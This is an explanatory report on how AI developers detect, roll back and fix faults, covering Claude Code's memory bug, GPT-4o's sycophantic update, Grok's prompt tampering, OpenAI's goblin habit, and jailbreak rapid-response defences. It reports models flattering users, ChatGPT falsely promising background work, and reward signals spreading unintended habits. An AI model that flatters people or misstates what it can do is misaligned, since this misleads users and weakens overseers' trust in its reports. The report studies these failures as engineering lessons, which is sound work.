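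The memory bug came from a change meant to save users money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. The servers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, and delete it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after that pays for the whole conversation to be processed again. Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning from idle sessions. The bug repeated this deletion on every later turn, so only the latest block of reasoning remained. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning about the current task.

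Every deletion also made the cached copy useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A support team that sorts reports by symptom could easily send "it forgets things" and "it uses up my allowance" to different engineers, even though one bug caused both.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. Some employees used different builds from the public and were also part of an internal experiment with message queues, which made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers also tested public builds, but an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The team took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

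Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 with access to the related code repositories, but missed it when running on Opus 4.6. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the engineers already knew the code contained a bug, and they don't report how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the length limit in the system prompt. Engineers then found the problem by ablation, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. The length limit caused a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20, four days after release.

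This procedure can also flag harmless lines. If a prompt has 40 lines and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a single evaluation will wrongly flag two lines on average, and more evaluations will add more false alarms. The drop is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared on two models, though both results came from the same test.

### What users could show

Some users had collected their own evidence before Anthropic published its account on April 23. The best known is an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. Nolan's summary in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) says that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once, and that it made more mistakes.

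Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He argued that part of the analysis misread the data. Since February the program had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen and from locally stored transcripts, so its absence there didn't show that the model had stopped reasoning. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. When another user described worse behaviour even at high effort, Cherny asked for a report through the bug command, to find out whether the behaviour was a fault or "within variance". Medium was still the default when he wrote, so the memory bug was also active.

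Both made valid points. Cherny's objection concerned the reasoning, but the logs also recorded what the agent read and edited. InfoQ found that the reported symptoms closely matched Anthropic's eventual explanation. However, Laurenzo dated the decline from late February, and the first of Anthropic's three changes came on March 4, so something else must explain the earliest part of the decline. One candidate is a February 9 change that let the model determine how long to reason.

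Estimates of the damage also varied widely. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure is for the effect of one prompt line on one evaluation, so the two can't be compared directly. Neither measures how much worse a typical customer's work became.

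### The promises of 2025, seven months later

Anthropic's September 2025 promises are a rough test of whether it had learned from the earlier incident. They had some effect, mainly on the layer that had failed in 2025.

| Promise in September 2025 | What happened in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | Several weeks of tests missed the length limit, and broader tests found it only after release. |
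| Continuous quality evaluations on live systems | Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the serving software were sound, but its evaluations didn't initially reproduce the faults in Claude Code. |
| Faster debugging from user reports, without loss of privacy | User reports led the engineers to the causes, but tracing the memory bug still took more than a week. |

The quick confirmation about the serving software suggests that the new checks worked there, although Anthropic doesn't credit them. An evaluation that calls the API directly would have passed throughout March and April. Anthropic's release process already included small canary groups in 2025. But in April 2026 it promised gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence, so it probably hadn't used them consistently for changes to Claude Code.

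The public explanation didn't come any faster. Anthropic published its postmortem 43 days after the first fault began in 2025, and 50 days after the first change in 2026. A commentator in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, called the second postmortem "a constructive step" but questioned its timing. Nolan describes users who felt the company had spent weeks implying they were to blame. This matters for diagnosis as well as public relations, because Anthropic relies on these users for detailed reports.

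The new commitments dealt more directly with the product. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might trade intelligence for something else would have a "soak period", in which a new version runs for a while before wider release. More employees would use the exact public build, as OpenAI's employees had since October. That would probably help, but it wouldn't have been enough to catch the memory bug, which the display change hid in public builds too.

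### AI judges that look for a worsening mood

All these investigations began with complaints. Developers also search conversations for failures that users don't report. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI does this with AI judges, which are models that grade another model's outputs. The method assumes that people react when an assistant fails them, sometimes without realising that it has. A judge reads a past conversation and checks whether the user's mood gets worse and, if so, whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. Grouping the judges' findings then lets engineers see which problems recur.

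Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant particular cells or entire rows. ChatGPT did not ask which or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted the rows, and the user returned to say that all the data was gone. The mistake would have been hard to recognise from the code alone. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours.

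Sheahan tested whether the judges would rediscover known differences between models. They found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had a less colloquial tone, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings agreed with public reactions and release notes.

More capable models were also better judges. On a test set that human experts had graded for severity from 0 to 7, GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier. This was true both for agreement with the experts' grades and for F1, which combines the share of real problems a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Longer reasoning also improved the severity grades, but by less than using a more capable judge did.

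Those scores probably overstate the judges' precision in live use, because the test set deliberately contained a higher share of problem conversations than ordinary traffic does. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real violations and 2% of harmless conversations. If half of the test conversations contain violations, 98% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 31% if only 1% of live conversations contain them. A person or another check then has to separate the real violations from the false alarms.

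A doubled rate of violations helps an engineer decide which conversations to read first, but most violations can still be in the other conversations. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they contain only about 10% of all violations. The method is weakest on failures that please the user, such as GPT-4o's flattery or the shop's false promise of a refund.

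A user's worsening mood doesn't prove that the assistant did anything wrong. In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), Oxford researchers studied Claude conversations and found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, though a refusal is sometimes the right answer. A Stanford group in the same pilot found that friction was common and often useful, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and Sheahan stresses that it isn't a target for the model to optimise. That restriction is important because a model that learned to keep people cheerful might stop telling them unwelcome things.

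### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

OpenAI's judges read only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. This respects people's choices, but engineers may miss faults that mostly affect users who opt out. Anthropic instead built Clio, a tool that lets analysts study how people use Claude without opening individual conversations.

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude to summarise each conversation, for example by topic, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and description. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone. Analysts see the groups arranged from broad to narrow. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics,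 Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic has used Clio to find faults in its safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's results with those of the automatic filters that flag harmful use, and found that the filters often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. The filters also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information. When Anthropic let Claude operate a computer in October 2024, staff used Clio to look for risks that earlier tests hadn't anticipated.

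The privacy protections also limit what analysts can find. A rule that hides small groups will hide rare failures, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company accepts this loss of privacy when it considers the danger serious enough, but the same loss is harder to justify when the problem is a coding agent that has become forgetful.

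Clio existed in August 2025, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in the postmortem, and it isn't well suited to finding that kind of fault. Replies with stray Thai characters would have been scattered across conversations about recipes, taxes and code, so grouping by topic wouldn't have brought them together. An analyst would have had to suspect the fault already and ask about it.

Asking the right question has become a central problem with the current version of the tool, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to *Clio* (2024). A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use it on about 250,000 conversations each: the Stanford and Oxford teams and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

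A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on the real data.

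Engineers can still trace some faults without reading private text. The 2025 routing error sent short requests to servers meant for long ones, so in principle a program could have found it by comparing each request's length with the type of server that received it. A bug report gives engineers the text with the user's consent. Users can also examine their own records, as Laurenzo did, if the records still exist. A participant in the bcherny thread who claimed to have written that analysis said that Claude Code deletes local logs after 20 days by default. Most users no longer had the older sessions to compare with by the time they suspected a decline.

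## Rolling a model back

Engineers can roll back a release before they know what is wrong with it, if they have reason to think the previous version worked better. A rollback is therefore one of the fastest ways to contain a failure whose cause may take weeks to trace. But it can take a day to finish, and it repairs less than people often assume.

### What a rollback needs

To roll back, a developer must have kept the earlier version in a form that still runs. A text file is enough for a system prompt, but for a model the developer must keep the weights together with the serving software and settings used with them, because old weights may behave differently on newer software.

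An old model also needs chips to run on. A large model fills the memory of its servers, so a company can't keep every past version loaded. If a company needs 900 of its 1,000 servers to handle traffic, engineers can take only 100 out of service at a time. Loading and checking the old model might take two hours per batch, so the full rollback would take 20 hours. Restoring a prompt needs no spare servers, and it took a minute in the shoe shop.

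Prompts and tools have to work with the old version too. Suppose the shop's supplier releases a model that follows instructions better, and the shop cuts its long refund instructions to a few lines. If the supplier then rolls the model back, the short prompt runs on a model that needed the long one, and refund mistakes could rise even though the shop has changed nothing since. An emergency rollback comes without the notice a company can give customers when it retires a model on schedule. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, for example, describes a limited period in which organisations can keep using some older models while they adapt their workflows.

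Somebody also needs the authority to order the rollback, and preferably a rule for when to do it. Rules are easiest to apply when software can count the warning sign. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began rolling back a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in June 2025 after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The company had released the version less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's responses.

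### What returns at each layer

Rolling back the weights restores the old behaviour in every conversation. Training works all of an update's changes into the same set of numbers, so engineers can't remove one change and keep the rest without training again. Rolling back the serving software restores the old way of running the model and picking tokens, but doesn't change what the model has learned. Restoring an old filter changes which answers reach users but not what the model writes.

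Engineers can roll back prompts and settings more selectively than a model. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened reasoning at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want a more careful answer. On February 4 it restored Extended and left the other two at their reduced levels.

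### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It expected users to notice little difference, so it didn't announce the change in advance. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that it didn't want this behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

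Several changes probably combined to cause the flattery. The update included work on user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy too. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published just after the rollback, attributed the error to too much weight on short-term feedback.

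Offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work hadn't yet become part of the release process. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

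The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them, so users would tend to rate it well whether or not its advice was good. The testers' unease was vague, but training hadn't optimised the model to please them in particular. Willison likewise thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

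### OpenAI's promises and its later releases

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It planned to let volunteers sometimes try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch, and to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. Its first statement had also promised users a choice of default personalities.

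The personalities had arrived by January 2026, when users could pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI (2026). The company also announces much smaller changes than it used to. In March 2026, for example, it published a note about making GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". But it hasn't been fully consistent in announcing changes, since the release notes mention the January cut in reasoning time only in an entry dated February 4. The notes list limitations for a voice update and for the model o3-pro in June 2025, but no model entry from then until August 2026 has a similar heading.

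OpenAI has kept working to reduce flattery. In August 2026, it described an updated GPT-5.6 Sol as offering a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful. This describes the behavior the company wanted, but doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

The promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check from outside, because OpenAI doesn't publish release notes for launches it blocks. The o4-mini rollback, five weeks after the postmortem, shows that the company would withdraw an update quickly. However, it was responding to an automated count, which is much easier to act on than a tester's feeling that something is off.

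### Reverting prompts and code: Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public posts on the social network X. When it misbehaved in 2025, xAI repeatedly traced the cause to the instructions and code around the model.

In February, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes an xAI engineer who blamed an employee's change to the prompt and said the company reverted it as soon as users pointed it out.

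The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, taxes and business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. The fault lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, which adds that xAI didn't explain how the change had initially gone unnoticed. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

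Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that fed into Grok unexpectedly brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and used ablations to find the lines responsible. These were instructions not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they led Grok to echo extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot, removed the old code and restructured the system.

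The measures promised in May were poorly suited to this failure. A review of prompt edits can miss a change elsewhere in the code that adds instructions, and the public can't see those instructions in a published prompt. Monitoring seems to have worked better, since staff saw the problem by morning. But the 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so Grok stayed online for at least three hours after they noticed. They could have paused it first and run the ablations afterwards.

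Removing the old instructions may not have removed the whole cause. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt to encourage "politically incorrect" claims. Experts told Czopek that Grok's training and the material it drew on, which included posts on X, probably contributed. Reverting a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned from its training data. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, as already planned, and Czopek thought the same factors were likely to persist in the new model.

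### What a rollback can't do

A developer can only replace the copies it controls. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download and run. If OpenAI later found a serious fault, it could publish corrected weights and ask people to switch, but the faulty copies would keep working on other people's machines.

A rollback also doesn't reverse what people did on a model's advice. If GPT-4o encouraged someone to send an angry resignation letter on Saturday, rolling the model back on Monday didn't restore their job. X users had taken screenshots of Grok's July posts, and the screenshots kept circulating after the posts were gone. The damage can be even harder to undo when an agent has deleted files or sent money.

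The old version may have the same fault in a milder form. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as "more balanced", and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described the model as people-pleasing ten months later. Suppose the old version gave flattering bad advice in 5% of personal conversations and the update in 15%. A rollback alone would remove two thirds of the failures and leave the other third.

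Users also lose whatever the update improved. Rolling back GPT-4o removed its fresher data along with the flattery, because both were part of the same update. In a product that handles private files, the lost improvement could be a security fix, and the rollback would bring back the vulnerability.

A new AI feature has no earlier version to restore, so the company can only roll it back by removing it. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) reports that one such feature in Google Earth lasted one day and another, a photo tool in Meta's Instagram, lasted one week.

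### Users who want the old version

People build habits around a model, and some become fond of it, so they lose something when it is withdrawn, even if the replacement is better by most measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some paying users objected strongly. They wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to the new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and used their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

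OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice, but kept it available to developers through the API. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and some were very attached to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model before the withdrawal.

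Withdrawals have since become faster and more routine. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT and Codex for October 14, 2026, less than six months after its launch. The Chinese report *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5"; 新智元, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no legacy option and that automated agents running on the model would stop working at once.

*ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę* (Banasiak, 2026) reports that OpenAI will next remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats, on December 23, a month after it began rolling out GPT-6.2 Sol there. The company wants the computing capacity for newer models and plans to retire models two generations old as a rule. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) quotes a user calling the change "painful" and reports that fans consider the replacement inferior. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 scored much higher than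 GPT-6, including 71.7% against 47.4% on understanding images, but the tests did not compare it with GPT-5.6, the model these users are losing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page that already covers GPT-6.2, lists GPT-5.6 Sol as a separate choice and doesn't mention the retirement date. Clearer notice would take the company very little effort and give people time to test their prompts on the new model.

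This attachment is evidence of the harm that withdrawing a model can do, but it is poor evidence that the model is good for people. Part of GPT-4o's appeal was the same sycophancy that had led OpenAI to roll back the April update. Keeping an old model available for everyone who likes it would also preserve its faults and take up server capacity. A fixed retirement date, with time to adapt and tools for recreating a preferred tone, seems a fair compromise for most users, though it does less for those who relied on the model for company.

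### How much evidence to wait for

Early evidence of a fault is usually weak, and waiting for better evidence exposes more people to it. The choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the new version is faulty, H the daily harm it does if it is, and B the daily benefit it brings if it isn't. Rolling back a day sooner avoids an expected harm of pH and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p)B. It is worth doing when

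pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H).

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, a 10% chance of a fault is enough to justify a rollback. If the harm and benefit are equal, the developer should roll back only once a fault is more likely than not. The work and risk of the rollback itself raise these thresholds somewhat.

By this reasoning, OpenAI should probably have acted before Sunday. People were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, while the update was expected to bring only modest improvements. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if false alarms had delayed half of them by a week each, users would have waited a total of two and a half extra weeks for improvements that year. Holding back the April update when the testers first raised doubts would have inconvenienced users even less, because nobody outside the small A/B test was using it yet.

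Users complain after many releases, and a company that rolled back every one of them would rarely improve its models. A rollback also leaves engineers without the live evidence they need to find the cause of the problem, unless they save the failing conversations and keep a copy of the new version for internal testing.

Developers can roll a model back in steps. They can stop a rollout partway, return most users to the old version and keep 5% on the new one while they investigate. They can also change the prompt first, as OpenAI did on Sunday night. That was a stopgap while the servers changed over, because a prompt can counteract a trained habit but can't remove it. When a public bot is praising Hitler, even a 5% share is too much, and the right first step is to switch it off.

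## Turning a known failure into a fix that lasts

A rollback removes an update's improvements along with its fault, so engineers usually want to release the update again without the fault. They have to choose where to make the fix, check that it works on cases beyond the one reported, and keep later versions from undoing it.

### Where to make the fix

The shoe shop's false refund promises could be stopped at several points in the system. An employee could add a line about sale shoes to the system prompt, or a filter could block any reply that promises a refund on them. The harness could look up the item and insert the right rule into the conversation. The supplier could also retrain the model on better examples or with a reward signal that penalises answers that omit necessary exceptions.

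| Place | Usual speed | Reach | Common side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | One product | Weakens other instructions |
| Filter | Hours or days | Every reply that passes through it | Blocks some harmless answers |
| Harness | Days | The situations that the code handles | New software bugs |
| Training data | Weeks or months | Every product that uses the new model | Changes behaviour on unrelated requests |
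| Reward signal | Weeks or months | Every product that uses the new model | Rewards habits that nobody intended |

A prompt line is quick to add, but the model may not always follow it, and the line can do harm elsewhere, as the length limit in Claude Code's prompt did. A harness fix is more dependable when software can look up the answer. The shop's database already records which boots were on sale, so the model doesn't have to work it out. Filters suit failures that are easy to recognise and much worse than a wrongly blocked answer. Retraining is worth the wait when the fault is a general habit such as flattery, which appears in too many kinds of conversation to list.

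Developers often use a quick fix until a slower one is ready. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did this in 2026, when its cars were at risk of driving into standing water on fast roads. According to a recall notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by April 20, while engineers were still developing the full remedy.

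People can forget what a temporary fix does while it is still in place. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 hid a second bug for eight months, until engineers removed the workaround. Each temporary fix should therefore have a note beside it that gives the reason for the fix and the test the system must pass without it.

### Making a regression test

The first step is to reproduce the failure by running the failed question many times with the same model, prompt and settings. The shop's chatbot got 11 of 50 refund questions wrong, or 22%. If it fails that often on the boots question, a single attempt has a 78% chance of giving the right answer, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

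Next she shortens the conversation. She deletes the greeting, then the questions about sizes, and restores either one if the chatbot stops failing without it. A short test takes less compute to run and makes the cause easier to see. She should also keep the original conversation, because some faults appear only after a long history or a pause. For example, a test that started a fresh session would never have triggered Claude Code's memory bug.

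She then writes variants with other shoes, wordings and languages. Some should have the opposite answer, such as a question about full-price boots, which the shop does refund. She should keep some variants away from whoever makes the fix, and especially out of the training data. Otherwise the model may learn the answers to those particular questions without learning the rule.

The pass rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop wants a version to answer each question correctly 99% of the time, and runs each question 20 times. If the rule demands 20 correct answers, a version that just meets the goal will fail on a given question 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20). If the rule allows one mistake, that version passes 98% of the time, while one that is right only 80% of the time passes 7% of the time. Allowing one mistake is a reasonable compromise for a refund question, but for requests for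 instructions on making a weapon, the developer might prefer the stricter rule and accept the false alarms.

With 50 questions, even the good version has a 57% chance of failing at least one under the more lenient rule. The engineer should therefore rerun a failed question, perhaps 100 times, before she blocks a release. Using a single reply per question is much worse. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites an experiment on small open models in which single replies missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't changed.

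The finished test should run even on releases that seem unrelated to refunds. Someone also has to maintain it, because if the shop starts refunding sale shoes, the old test will fail a chatbot that correctly says they can be refunded.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but stubborn habit that needed fixes in several layers. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the replies asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither figure seemed alarming at the time.

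Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per reply was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

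To find the rest, OpenAI used Codex to compare the model's replies to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creature words higher. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been closer to half.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion in replies without the prompt as in replies with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the favoured replies contained goblins. Developers then used replies written by the model as examples in later training, which made the next model more likely to write about goblins in any setting. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, and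 an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This is good evidence for the loop, although OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to confirm it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But a third of them had come from outside Nerdy, so retiring it couldn't have been a complete fix. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone should check the examples before deleting every one that contains a suspect word.

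These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention these or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Without that exception, the model might have struggled to help with legitimate tasks involving animals, such as building a website for pigeon racing.

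The habit was still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the line for Codex users who want the goblins back. If the company had traced the cause in November, when it first measured the rise, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5 altogether. Goblins were also easy to count, because a computer can search for a word. If a reward slightly favoured flattery or false confidence, that habit could spread in the same way, and engineers would find it much harder to measure.

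### How far a fix reaches

Engineers usually learn of a failure from a few examples, but other users will phrase the same request differently, and attackers will do so on purpose. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse, and new defences against them often fail within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing just one example.

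The experiments tested five defences against six families of attack. For each family, the defence was given one or more successful examples, and a language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate them. The defence learned from the resulting imitations and from harmless messages, and was then tested on new attacks of the same kind and on altered variants it had not seen.

The best defence retrained a small model that screens each message before the chatbot answers. After one example from each family of attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on seen variants and 93.6% on unseen ones, averaged over three chatbots. The fix worked beyond the reported cases, but an unseen variant that would once have succeeded was about 16 times as likely to get through as a seen one.

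Without the imitations, the attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another defence, which used rules that match patterns of text, also did well on seen variants but lost much more of its effect on unseen ones, probably because an attacker can change the wording while keeping the trick.

Peng and colleagues also measured how often each defended system refused harmless messages from WildChat. Refusals rose under every defence, though only slightly under the best one. That defence was trained on other harmless WildChat messages, so it might refuse more often with a different group of users.

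The results are two years old. Researchers also chose the variants, whereas real attackers who knew how the defence worked could look for its weak points. The approach works only after a developer has noticed a successful attack, so it suits harms that build up over many uses and is a poor safeguard where one answer could cause a disaster.

Failures in real products since then suggest that narrow fixes are common. The review of prompt edits that xAI had promised didn't prevent Grok's failure in July 2025, which came from other code. OpenAI's first check covered only goblins and gremlins, and the raccoons and pigeons were discovered months later. Neither case had a controlled comparison like that of Peng and colleagues, so these cases can't show how often fixes fall short.

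### Overcorrection and negative flips

A fix can also cause errors in cases it wasn't meant to change. For example, the shop's autumn error rate of 1% comes entirely from the 5% of refund questions that concern sale shoes. If a new prompt line stops all of those mistakes but makes the chatbot deny valid refunds in 2% of questions about full-price shoes, the overall error rate rises to 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02). The chatbot would still pass every test about sale shoes, so only the variants with the opposite answer would reveal the problem.

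Engineers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all cases that flip in this way. *MUSCLE* (2024), which presents a method for making updates more compatible, writes it as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old version right and new version wrong],

where N is the number of cases and the sum adds 1 for each negative flip. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, while 6% of cases newly fail and 11% are newly solved (80 − 6 + 11 = 85). The negative flip rate is 6%, although the headline figure is a gain of five points. Some researchers, including Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count only the cases that the old version got right. By their definition the rate is 7.5% (6/80), so it's important to check which one a paper uses.

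Xu and Wu measured how often recent commercial models got worse on individual questions. They sent 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a reliable decline on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but performance reliably declined on 6% of the problems. The score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, while performance declined on 8.3% of the prompts.

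As a check, they shuffled the labels showing which model wrote each reply. For each comparison, their procedure found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles, so chance is unlikely to explain the flips. However, they chose tests on which the models gave inconsistent results, because questions that every model always gets right can't show a change. Flip rates for routine work are probably lower.

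How much a flip matters also depends on whether a person or a program reads the answer. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. A person would hardly notice those differences, but they might break a program that expects an exact format.

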